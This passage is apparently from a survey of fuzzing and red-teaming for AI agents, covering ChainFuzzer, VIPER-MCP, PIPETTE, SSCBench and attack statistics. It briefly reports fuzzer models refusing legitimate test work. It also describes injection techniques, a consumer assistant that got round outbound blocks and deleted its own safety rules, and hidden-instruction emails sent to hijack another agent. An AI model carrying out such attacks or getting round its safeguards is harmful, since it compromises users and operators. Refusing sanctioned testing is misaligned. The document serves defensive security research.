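The paper also does not compare ChainFuzzer directly with AgentFuzz on the same applications. It reports no CVE numbers or developer confirmations, whereas most of AgentFuzz's findings received CVE numbers. Such outside checks matter more for ChainFuzzer's larger total because some of its findings depend on a broad definition of a vulnerability.

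### When running code is the tool's job

A tool designed to run commands fits ChainFuzzer's description of a tool with a sink, because its input reaches a function that runs commands. The command oracle reports a vulnerability even when the agent runs a command that the user asked for. The paper describes no exclusion for such tools.

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, chose the opposite rule for their fuzzer, which tests servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. They do not count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to perform the privileged operation. One vulnerability they did count is in the computer-use agent bytebot, whose file-writing tool inserts the file's path into a shell command that runs with administrator rights. A hostile path can therefore run commands as administrator inside the agent's container. This is plainly a defect, because a file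 name should not run a program, and a developer can fix it by passing the path separately from the command.

This stricter rule suits a search for coding mistakes, but it would exclude the patch example, whose last tool is supposed to run files. ChainFuzzer's broader rule includes that case along with many harmless ones. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask what the user authorised. The user in the example agreed to run a patch, but not whatever a stranger had put in the file. The tester therefore needs to know where the payload came from, and can't learn that from the last tool's code.

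### Payloads from users and from outside content

ChainFuzzer injects payloads in two ways. User-driven injection puts the payload in the user's request, and environment-driven injection puts it in something a tool reads, such as a web page, a downloaded file or a database record. ChainFuzzer chooses between them based on how data enters the chain, and tests both if both are plausible. The table shows the number of confirmed vulnerabilities.

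| What the payload reached | From the user | From outside content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Request to a web address | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Evaluation of text as code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Database query | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Web-page template | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| All | 225 | 140 | 365 |

Web requests are the only type in which outside content accounts for more than half. Wu and colleagues explain that agents often take addresses from pages they retrieved, while the text of a command more often comes from the user.

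For the 225 user-driven findings, the paper assumes a malicious user of an agent that somebody else hosts. Such a user could attack the provider's server and perhaps other customers' data, much as in the AgentFuzz cases. The same finding may be harmless when someone runs an assistant such as OpenClaw on their own computer, because they can already open a terminal and run any command. The paper does not separate the results by how people normally deploy each application. Of the user-driven findings, 135 involve running commands or code, and someone who uses the agent alone on their own machine could ignore most of these.

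The 140 environment-driven findings matter in both settings because the victim is the person who asks for the task. They resemble indirect prompt injection, but the attacker does not always need to give the model instructions. The file in the patch example can contain only a malicious program, so a classifier that looks for injected instructions would have nothing to detect. A model that ignored every command hidden in web pages would still run the program, because the user asked for a patch.

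These 140 findings don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. ChainFuzzer writes both the user's request and the payload, and in some tests it puts the payload straight into a tool's result. A real attacker would have to get a page into the search results and then wait for someone to make a suitable request. VeriGrey's tests kept the user's task fixed and searched for text that would divert the agent, which is closer to what an outside attacker could do. A company could combine the methods by checking how often its own users' requests lead the agent through the chains that ChainFuzzer finds.

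Wu and colleagues recommend limiting what a dangerous tool accepts, for instance by allowing web requests only to approved hosts. They also suggest that data passed between tools carry a record of its origin, so that the application can refuse to use text from a web page as a database query. These rules should work well where outside text should never reach the sink. In the patch example, the user's task requires running a downloaded file, so a strict rule would block the task. The application would have to run the file in a sandbox, or show the user where it came from and ask for approval.

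Recording origins also has limits. *AGATE* points out that a check on tool calls can observe a proposed call but not what the programs or remote services behind it do. If a downloaded script fetches a second script, the application may have no record of the second.

### Testing tool descriptions and tool servers

The chain also depends on the model understanding each tool, normally from only the tool's name, description and list of arguments. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these descriptions are good enough. It generates ordinary user requests and looks for cases where the tool stops with an error or the agent gives a wrong answer.

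Errors are easy to detect. To detect wrong answers, ToolFuzz asks the same question in several equivalent ways, such as with "SF" and "San Francisco". If the tool's description is clear, the agent should call it with the same arguments and get the same result each time. As a third check, a language model answers the questions itself, and another model compares the majority answer with the agent's. ToolFuzz reports a problem only if all three checks fail.

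One of the tools searched PubMed, a database of medical papers. When the agent was asked for cancer papers from 2020, it returned one from 2024. The tool's description didn't mention PubMed's special notation for dates, so the model had added the year to the search words. The researchers fixed this by improving the description.

The researchers tested ToolFuzz on 32 tools from the LangChain framework and 35 they had written themselves. It found 41 distinct runtime errors with 3,297 prompts. Asking GPT-4o for test prompts found a similar number of errors but took six to nine times as many prompts. Wrong answers were harder to identify. ToolFuzz flagged 1,156 prompts for wrong answers, but manual inspection showed that 534 of them (46%) were false alarms. For the two simpler methods, the false alarm rate was above 90%.

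Most of these faults affect reliability rather than security, but the method could help with both. When a model rewrote the description of LangChain's command-line tool using the failures ToolFuzz found, the agent's success rate on file tasks rose from about 22% to 30%. *ToFu* also uses descriptions to guide a fuzzer, but it checks whether the tool's code enforces the limits they imply, on the principle that a tool should always treat arguments written by a model as untrusted. Milev and colleagues left testing several tools together to future work. ChainFuzzer does this for security flaws.

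VIPER-MCP searches for coding mistakes on a much larger scale. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 public repositories of tool servers and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which have CVE numbers. The fuzzer works much like AgentFuzz, but they counted a finding only if the tool produced an observable effect.

That is about one finding per 376 repositories, whereas ChainFuzzer reports about 18 per application. ChainFuzzer tested large agents with about 50 tools each, counted routes through several tools and included more types of sink, so the difference does not show that tool servers are safer.

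VIPER-MCP's tests also show that a model can accidentally mask a flaw. In a server called context-sync, the right payload was ready by the third round, but the model kept cleaning up its unusual characters before calling the tool. The fuzzer needed eight rounds to get the payload through and detect its effect. A tester who stopped earlier might have concluded that the tool was safe.

The fuzzer's own model can cause a similar mistake. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and judged the test prompts, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in at most two of 130 servers known to be vulnerable, because the model refused to write attacks. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced it, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of them. A report of no findings is therefore weak evidence of security until someone has checked that the fuzzer ran its attacks.

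In the main comparison, which used GPT-5.4, VIPER-MCP missed ten of the 130 vulnerable servers, or 7.7%. But 67 of the 130 were in the set because VIPER-MCP had discovered their flaws. If it found all of those again, it missed ten of the other 63, or about 16%.

A tester can avoid both problems with models by calling the server directly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes Corvus, a scanner that calls servers on the public internet this way. It sends test inputs to each tool and malformed messages to the server, and reports a problem if the server's reply reveals internal file paths or other private details. It also requests the list of tools twice and flags any definition that changed without notice, since a server could show a harmless tool at first and replace it later. MCP-Fuzzer's *fuzz results* page provides test servers with expected results, so that open-source developers who change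 the fuzzer can check that it still finds known flaws.

Direct scanning takes so little effort that it can produce very large counts of reported risks, but *Rethinking MCP Security* (2026) says it is unclear whether the risks reported for MCP servers are real vulnerabilities or artifacts of the measurement. Sun and colleagues' comparison gives some reason for that doubt. They ran two scanners on 130 servers that two security experts had found free of the relevant flaws, and the scanners flagged 32 and 56 of them as vulnerable. VIPER-MCP, which reports a flaw only after triggering it, flagged none.

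## What a count of successful attacks proves: a 2026 retraining experiment

To make a model safer, developers can also run an automated attack tool against an agent, keep every injection that works and train the backend model to ignore such text. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested whether a tool that finds more working attacks produces a safer agent (He, Wang et al., *PIPETTE*, 2026). In three of their four comparisons, training on the larger collection of attacks gave weaker protection.

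They compared two published tools. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe PISmith in a paper of that name, and Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) describe RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Both tools produce many variants and check each one, as a fuzzer does, but they are trained attackers and have no seed pool or mutators. A language model writes a group of injections for one of the attacker's goals. Each injection earns a reward *r* of 1 if the agent carries out the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The tool then computes

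*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

and adjusts the attacking model's weights so that injections with a positive *A* become more likely. A tester can read a fuzzer's seed pool to see what it has learned, but can't read a model's weights in that way.

### The larger collection

Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairs of user tasks and injection tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282, although its settings allowed twice as many attempts. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671).

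They then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to copy the actions it took when there was no injection. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions and earns a reward if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

The test used 40 pairs from AgentDojo, ten from each environment, and three attacks that the retrained models had not seen. One was ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating the parts of a chat. The other two were search programs that could rewrite an injection about 250 times per pair. The table gives the number of pairs broken by whichever attack did best.

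| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The first row shows a gap of eight pairs, while the other rows differ by only one or two. If the two results in the first row were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the tool with more working attacks "produced the weaker defense", but these numbers are too weak to support that claim. A safer conclusion is that PISmith's 2,850 extra attacks on Qwen3-4B brought no clear benefit.

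Supervised training seems to have given better protection, but it also made the agents less useful. With no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 62% of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks before retraining and 49% or 54% after supervised training, depending on the collection. Llama fell from 40% to about 16%. Some of the protection may therefore come from agents giving up whenever a document looks suspicious.

### Many wordings of a few techniques

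He and colleagues think both tools kept rewording a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished and then presenting the attacker's goal as the next one. A model trained on a thousand versions of this claim may learn to ignore it and still be vulnerable to other techniques.

The reward formula makes this likely. Suppose four injections in a group of 16 succeed, three with an old trick and one with a new trick. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for each of the four. Because the old trick appears three times, training reinforces it three times as strongly as the new one, and the next group will probably contain more of it.

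Both tools try to encourage variety in the wording of attacks. PISmith rewards less predictable text, mainly while successes are rare. Wen and colleagues tried rewarding RL-Hammer for injections that differed in their words or in a numerical measure of meaning. The attacking model often met these targets by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text at the beginning. They also found that the model often settled on one template, with the same sentences before and after any goal. They note that an attacker could then use the template without the model. A campaign that relies on one template could report thousands of successes with a single technique.

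To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the descriptions into vectors and built a dictionary *D* of 32 basic techniques. For a new description with vector *x*, they look for a short list of weights *γ* that minimises

½‖*x* − *Dγ*‖² + *λ*‖*γ*‖₁

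The first term measures how badly the dictionary reproduces the description, and the second penalises using many techniques at once. Another language model then rates how fully the best-matching techniques explain the new attack, and the researchers convert the rating to a scale from 0 to 1.

They built such dictionaries from each tool's attacks at nine points during training and tried to explain ChatInject attacks with them. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the first two points.

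The fall in PISmith's score is a reason to be careful with this measure, because each dictionary covers every attack found so far, and a growing collection can't lose a technique. The researchers suggest that repeated techniques may crowd out rare ones when they build the dictionary, which would make part of the decline a measurement error. They also haven't checked the rating model's judgments against people's, and they don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weak results. Wen and colleagues' own account of how their tool met its variety targets is more direct evidence.

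### PIPETTE

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, changes both the attack and the retraining. Its attacking model receives an additional reward for each successful injection, equal to 1 minus the share of the injection that the dictionary explains. Failed injections receive no additional reward, however strange their text. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so the additional reward for a new trick soon shrinks if the model keeps using it.

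In the example with 16 injections, suppose the dictionary fully explains the old trick and can't explain the new one. PIPETTE standardises the additional reward separately and gives it half the weight of the reward for success. Each use of the old trick then still earns about 1.6, while each use of the new one earns about 3.7.

PIPETTE then trains the agent to make two checks before it acts: whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The training also scores each word by comparing how likely the model would be to write it if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it. These scores show which part of a long run went wrong, whereas a single reward at the end doesn't distinguish an abandoned task from a stolen password.

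PIPETTE collected 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools, yet models retrained on its collection with the same two methods did best in all four settings. With the two methods respectively, the strongest attack broke eight and one of the 40 pairs on Qwen3-4B, and four and two on Llama. A large collection therefore isn't harmful in itself. Some of PIPETTE's advantage may come from training on 12 task pairs per step, while the other tools trained on four.

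After PIPETTE's full retraining, five fixed attacks succeeded on average in less than 0.5% of AgentDojo tests on both small models. When not under attack, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 user tasks, three more than before retraining. The search programs succeeded more often than the fixed attacks.

| Model | Pairs broken before PIPETTE | Pairs broken after PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
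| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

These results come from the stronger of the two search programs. Both used a model with only 4 billion parameters to write the attacks, and the researchers say a larger budget might break more pairs. They chose the 40 pairs because fixed attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rate across all of AgentDojo could be quite different from four out of 40. PIPETTE attacks only the original model, so it can't find weaknesses that the retraining creates.

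### Grouping findings by cause

Fuzzing researchers met the problem of duplicates long before language models. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a small program for decoding function names. They ran every input on 812 later versions of the program. If several inputs stopped causing crashes after the same repair, they counted those inputs as one bug. Nine bugs caused almost all of the crashes.

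The usual shortcuts gave far higher counts. AFL treats a crash as unique if its path through the code contains a new jump or lacks one that all earlier crashes shared. That rule counted 57,044 unique crashes, over 6,000 for each real bug. Stack hashing, one of three common methods listed by Manès and colleagues, compares the chain of function calls active at the time of the crash. It reduced the count to 595, still 66 times too high. About 16% of the hashes also matched more than one bug, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could have discarded the evidence of a real bug. *FuzzerAid* (2022) presents a way to group crashes automatically by their underlying fault, and its evaluation also uses developers' fixes to determine which crashes belong together.

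The inputs were also spread very unevenly across the bugs, with one bug accounting for 31,103 inputs and another for two. A single unusual crash may therefore reveal a new bug when a hundred others might not.

The repair test works well for ordinary code in an agent. A developer could repair one of the command tools in ChainFuzzer's results, rerun all 365 attacks and see how many stop working.

Prompt injection attacks are harder to group, because several changes may each stop the same attack, as with EchoLeak. A tester can switch on one repair at a time and record which attacks it stops. Suppose blocking outside images stops 480 of 500 successful emails and restricting the mail tool stops the other 20. A report of "500 successful attacks" would then describe two ways for data to leave the application. The tester should also group the emails by technique, because the model's tendency to follow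 the instructions in them is a separate weakness from the way the data leaves.

Random variation can make an ineffective repair appear to work. If an attack normally works in 30% of runs, it will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time even if the repair does nothing. The tester needs nine failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

Help Net Security suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques they tested, how well the agent resisted an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often the agent still finished its job. The answers would be more useful than a total attack count, as long as the vendor also explains how it decided that two techniques were distinct.

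### The arithmetic of a clean result

A fuzzing campaign that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because rare failures are easy to miss. A failure with a 2% chance per run has about a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 independent runs, and a 95% chance in 150.

A tester usually doesn't know the failure rate and wants to know how high it could be after *n* clean runs. The usual approach is to find the rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

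(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is the upper 95% bound. For more than about 30 runs, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For an assistant that reads thousands of messages, 100 runs without a successful attack are not much reassurance. A tester can learn very little from twelve runs, which is about as many as VeriGrey could make for each goal.

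The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and duplicates break this assumption. Suppose a tester tries ten techniques in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference. The 100 clean runs then contain only as much information as ten, and the bound rises from 3% to 26%. Repeating an input on a model set to always choose the most likely word adds even less, since the model will usually give the same answer.

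Attempts on the same task also tend to succeed or fail together, as in the repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. In AgentDojo tests on GPT-5-nano, Yin and colleagues found that PISmith succeeded in 24% of single attempts, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded in only 38% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been 94%. A tester with a fixed budget therefore often learns more from trying a new task than from repeating an old one.

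Even with independent runs, the bound applies only to inputs like those the fuzzer generates, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If one wording in a million always works, a fuzzer that picks wordings at random will almost certainly miss it in 100 runs, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

He and colleagues tested the unprotected Qwen3.6-27B on 420 AgentDojo pairs. A fixed attack that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions failed on all of them, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at 0.7%. AgentDojo's own well-known handwritten attack succeeded on 120 of the same pairs, more than a quarter. A tester who had used only the first attack, in however many wordings, could have reported an almost perfect result for a model that the second attack often defeated.

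A trained attacker can widen the gap further. Wen and colleagues tried two standard attack prompts against GPT-5 on 100 test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool calls, and neither succeeded in any of them. After training against GPT-5 and its smaller version, RL-Hammer succeeded in 72% of the cases. Yin and colleagues found a similar difference with GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo. Six fixed templates succeeded at most 2% of the time, while PISmith reached 52% in single attempts after training on a wider range of tasks.

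A clean result is still useful for comparing two versions of an application or for checking that an old flaw hasn't returned. It can also help estimate accidental failures if the test inputs resemble what real users send. For attacks, the report should state which techniques the fuzzer tried, how often it tried each one and whether it could adapt to the defence.

### SSCBench and the conditions for a valid test

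A run can also fail to test what the tester thinks it tests. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in fault injection, in which a tester deliberately introduces an error, such as a false reply from a tool, and watches how an agent handles it. These errors are not attacks, but fuzzers for agents also alter what tools return, so in fuzzing, too, it can be unclear what the agent saw.

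In one test, a user asks an airline agent to change a reservation. The researchers have blocked the change, but the tool reports success. The agent could discover the failure by looking up the reservation. If it tells the user that the flight has been changed, a tester may conclude that it ignored the evidence, but that is fair only if the agent had already looked up the reservation.

SSCBench has 120 cases in simulated retail and airline services, with 30 for each of four faults: a wrong return date, a wrong payment type, a wrong product option and a blocked change to a reservation. The researchers accepted a case only if the agent could have seen contradicting evidence before it first used the false information. They tested each of five models only on tasks it had already solved without a fault, for a total of 1,191 runs. For every run in the main analysis, they recorded when the evidence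 appeared and when the agent first used the affected information.

The results for the blocked reservation change, from one run per case and model, were:

| When the agent saw the evidence | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the information | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| All | 141 | 101 |

The false report misled the agents in 72% of all runs. But in only 17 of those 101 failures had the agent seen the evidence before relying on the report. Agents had seen the evidence in 57 runs, so their failure rate in those runs was 30%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false report in every run. DeepSeek never saw the evidence, and Terra saw it in time in only two of 25 runs, so we can learn almost nothing from their identical scores about how either model handles a contradiction.

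A more careful agent may both check more often and make fewer mistakes, so the table doesn't prove that timely evidence prevents errors. The researchers therefore also removed a cue that encouraged agents to look up the reservation. The number of agents that saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number misled rose from 76 to all 115. A small change to the interface can alter what a test measures, even when the fault and model stay the same. The timing also changed between repetitions in 11 of 89 case-model combinations.

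The agent's last message can also be misleading. In 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence, the agent had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. A tester who read only the ending would count these runs as successes for the agent, although it had already misinformed the user. A correction would come too late if a password had been stolen. One automatic judge, a language model that had the details of the fault, wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 20 runs in which people had found none.

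The rates come from two simulated services and four accidental faults, so they don't predict how agents respond to attacks, but the method also applies to fuzzing. An agent has resisted a malicious email only if it read the email, so a report should count the runs in which it did so separately. If the attack failed in all 100 runs but the agent opened the email in only 40, the upper bound on the attack's success rate once the agent reads the email is about 7%, not the 3% calculated from all 100 runs.

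## How fuzzing, penetration testing and red-teaming divide an assessment

A fuzzer can find a weakness only if its tester has chosen the relevant entry point and harmful goal, and the oracle detects the harm when it happens. Companies therefore also use penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which people look for weaknesses that nobody has thought to test for.

According to one definition of *penetration testing* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than a single weakness would. EchoLeak was such a combination.

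A red team has a wider task. NIST's *red team* defines it as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. NIST's *red team exercise* adds that the attack should reflect real-world conditions and target the organisation's missions or business processes. According to *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, a copy of a NIST security control, a penetration test may take place mainly in a laboratory, while a red-team exercise can include deceiving staff by email or telephone.

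NIST wrote these definitions for information systems in general, and people who test language models use "red-teaming" more loosely. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found it unclear what the term means and how it relates to red-teaming in cybersecurity. The table uses NIST's sense, in which red-teaming is mostly manual.

| | Fuzzing | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
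|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Trigger defined failures and measure how often they happen | Break into the system and document how | Reach a harmful goal as a real adversary would |
| Scope | Chosen entry points and failures | The agreed system, including its servers and accounts | Whatever leads to the goal, including staff and business processes |
| Who does the work | A program that an engineer sets up | Skilled security testers | A team that knows current attack methods and the business |
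| Access | Anything from outward behaviour to source code and tool logs | Anything from the target's name to full documentation | Usually what the imitated adversary would have |
| Output | Failing inputs, success rates and logs | Weaknesses, the steps that combine them, and repairs | The course of the attack, its damage and the defenders' response |
| Repeatability | High, although results vary between runs | Testers can repeat the steps they recorded, but not the search | Low, because staff learn from the exercise |
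| Main cost | Setting up the tests, then model fees | Expert time | Expert time from a larger group, including the defenders |

Penetration testers and fuzzing researchers use the terms "black-box" and "grey-box" differently. According to IEEE's *Penetration Testing*, a black-box tester starts with only the identity of the target, and a grey-box tester also gets something like a low-privilege account. In fuzzing, the terms describe what the fuzzer can observe during a run.

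Fuzzing saves the most money when an assessment is repeated. Once somebody has prepared an application for a tool such as AgentFuzz, a second campaign costs little more than the model fees, whereas a second penetration test needs experts again.

### Automated red-teaming and the fuzzing loop

Many products sold as automated red-teaming run a fuzzing loop. Several of them include Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one model writes variations on an attack prompt and the program scores them, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. In fuzzing terms, the surviving prompts are seeds, writing the variations is mutation and the scores are feedback.

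NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes the usual arrangement of three models. An attacker model generates a prompt suited to the application, the target responds, and a grader model evaluates whether the attack succeeded. The target can be a bare model or a whole application.

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, compare the most widely used open-source tools:

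- garak, from Nvidia, is a scanner that a tester runs from the command line. It has dozens of categories of probes, for weaknesses such as prompt injection, bias and invented facts, and its detectors check the answers.
- PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a programming kit. A tester combines converters that translate or encode a prompt, attack strategies that can run over several messages, and scorers that judge the result. It also handles images, audio and video.
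- promptfoo works from a configuration file. Its plugins write test inputs for a chosen weakness, and its strategies determine how to deliver them, for example in a long conversation or with the letters disguised.

A tester can use such tools to send a fixed list of prompts or to generate new ones for each application. In *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?*, Sauter, who works for promptfoo's developer, argues that fixed lists rarely succeed. Her example is a hotel-finding chatbot that rejects any message that isn't about a trip. It might reject 10,000 copied attack prompts as off-topic, while an attack inside a request for a hotel in Miami would have a better chance. Her company sells the alternative, but VeriGrey's results also support her argument, since its attacks worked less often when they weren't linked to the user's task.

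Sauter uses "fuzzing" only for sending fixed lists, so her criticism doesn't apply to fuzzers that adapt, such as VeriGrey or PROMPTFUZZ. A buyer who sees "fuzzing" or "automated red-teaming" in a brochure should ask whether the tool changes its next prompt in response to the last answer.

Jannawar's (2026) master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, directly compares a fixed prompt library with an evolutionary search. The library had 279 prompts taken from competitions and research papers, while the search developed new prompts from ten jailbreaks. A hardened test application resisted the library, but the search succeeded against it in the fifth generation of prompts. Jannawar ran the search only once per application, so the result shows that adaptation can help but not how often it does.

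*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that its attack program, used against an agent that manages customer relations, succeeded in about 37% of cases at the first iteration, more than 85% within three and nearly 100% after ten. Independent attempts with a 37% chance each would succeed 75% of the time within three attempts and 99% within ten. Repetition alone could therefore explain much of the rise, although real attempts on the same task are rarely independent.

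Fixed lists of prompts are still useful for comparing two versions of an application, because they take few resources to run and a tester can send the same prompts to both.

Testers need to check the grader with either approach. NVISO's consultant built a small chatbot with three tools, which looked up the weather, fetched company documents and sent mail. Ordinary users were allowed to use only the weather tool, but the application enforced this rule only by telling the model about it. In the first test with promptfoo, the grader passed 93.33% of the cases. The consultant read the answers, found a failure the grader had missed and corrected the figure to 86.66%.

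These percentages fit 15 test cases, so the grader had caught one break out of two. When the consultant added a strategy that kept rewriting the prompts, the pass rate fell to 73.3%, or four breaks in 15. That difference is too small to attribute to the strategy. A log of tool calls would have been a more reliable oracle than the grader, since it records whether the chatbot fetched the document. A simple fix is for the application to check the user's permissions in code before it runs a tool.

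### Dreadnode's 674 attacks in three hours

The security company Dreadnode has added another model on top of this arrangement. An operator describes the aim in ordinary language, and an agent chooses the attacks, runs them and writes the report. In May 2026, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers of Dreadnode reported a test of Llama Scout, an open model that Meta had released in April 2025. The agent worked on 68 harmful goals with three attack methods and five settings for disguising the prompt, including no disguise. It completed 674 attacks, involving 7,727 trials, in about three hours, without the operator writing any code.

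The paper reports a success rate of 85%, the share of attacks that produced a "finding" (573 of 674). It lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The number of findings of medium severity or higher, 421, equals the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined, so the other 152 findings, all of low severity, are almost certainly refusals. Full jailbreaks made up 59.5% of attacks, or 62.5% with partial ones included.

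The rates for individual methods don't fit the total either. Two of the three attack methods reached 100% and TAP reached 96%, so no average of the three could be as low as 85%. The researchers may have calculated these rates per goal, counting a goal as achieved if at least one attempt succeeded.

The speed is useful, but the test was narrow. The target was a bare model, so the test did not cover mail, tools or permissions. Moonshot AI's Kimi both wrote the attacks and judged them. The researchers did not compare the agent with a human expert, and they acknowledge that a full assessment would take days. The 401 jailbreaks average about six per goal, so many of them may have the same cause.

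Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that the agent sometimes refuses to plan a legitimate test because its model classifies the request as harmful. VIPER-MCP had the same problem when its model refused to write attacks. The article also points out that if one operator can produce hundreds of findings in an afternoon, the scarce skill is deciding which of them matter.

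### What people found in browsers, a consumer agent and Microsoft's products

The security company Trail of Bits took a different approach in January 2026, when it reviewed several AI browsers. In Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the reviewers first divide the system into four zones: the agent's conversation, the servers that run the model, the websites where the user is logged in, and the rest of the internet. They then list four kinds of unwanted data flow:

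- Text from outside enters the conversation.
- Private data from a website enters the conversation.
- The conversation changes something on a website or in the browser, such as which account is logged in.
- Data from the conversation leaves in an outgoing request.

The reviewers combined these flows into attacks. In one, a hostile page got the agent to open another website, read the user's private data there and send it out. This worked because the agent reused the user's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. In another, the agent silently logged the user into an account the attacker controlled, where the user might later enter private information.

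An oracle for data theft would have missed the login attack, because no private data leaves at that moment. It could also have missed one of the ways the reviewers got data out, which was to have the agent request a made-up address on a permitted domain with the stolen text in the name. No such page existed, but a computer has to look up an address before connecting, and anyone who can see unencrypted lookups can read the text.

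A fuzzer could have found some of these attacks if a tester had set up the accounts and specified what it should detect, but it would have reported them as a long list of pages whose attacks worked. The reviewers recognized that the attacks had a common weakness in the browsers, which did not isolate the agent from the user's accounts. In ordinary browsers, the same-origin policy stops one website from reading another's data, and Trail of Bits proposes extending it to agents. After reading material from one site, the agent could send requests only to that site, and after reading from several, it could send none. A developer can implement this rule without predicting how an attacker will word the page, and a fuzzer can then test whether the rule holds.

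The vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so Trail of Bits didn't name the browsers. Readers therefore can't tell whether the vendors have fixed these flaws.

In an engagement described on Mondaq in 2026, testers took over the cloud environment of a consumer assistant through its ordinary chat window. The assistant ran commands on request. When a restriction blocked its outbound connection, it tried one service after another until the testers had full administrator access to its container. They found its safety rules in text files that the assistant's own account could edit, deleted the rules and used the assistant to scan its surroundings. They also collected passwords and keys, and had the assistant write an email with hidden instructions meant to hijack another user's agent.

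A fuzzer could easily have detected that the assistant ran commands. But most fuzzers return to a clean state before trying the next input, while these testers used each success to start the next step. A tester would also be unlikely to write an oracle that detects deletion of the safety rules without knowing that the assistant could edit them. The testers don't name the product, so outsiders can't check their own account of the test, which also promotes their services.

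*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team conducted between 2021 and October 2024. Many of them concern the difference between a model and a product. In one operation, the team manually wrote prompts in a less common language to learn the names of internal functions, planted instructions that made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data.

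Another operation targeted an application that processed video with an old version of FFmpeg, a common video program. A malicious file could make the server send requests to internal systems. A prompt fuzzer would not have tested video uploads, but an ordinary scan for outdated software would probably have detected the old version. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment.

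Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from the possible damage and work backwards to the attack, and to try simple methods before elaborate ones. They use PyRIT to generate prompt variants, test at scale and estimate how likely a failure is. People set priorities, define new kinds of harm and judge answers that take specialist knowledge to assess. A model can recognise hate speech fairly well, but the team needed experts to assess medical content and worked with psychologists on how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress.

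Microsoft also separates red-teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark compares models on the same questions, which works only for harms that somebody has already defined. A red team looks for new harms, and its findings can become questions in later benchmarks.

### Experiments that compare people with programs

These examples were selected because people succeeded, so they can't show how people and programs compare in general. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

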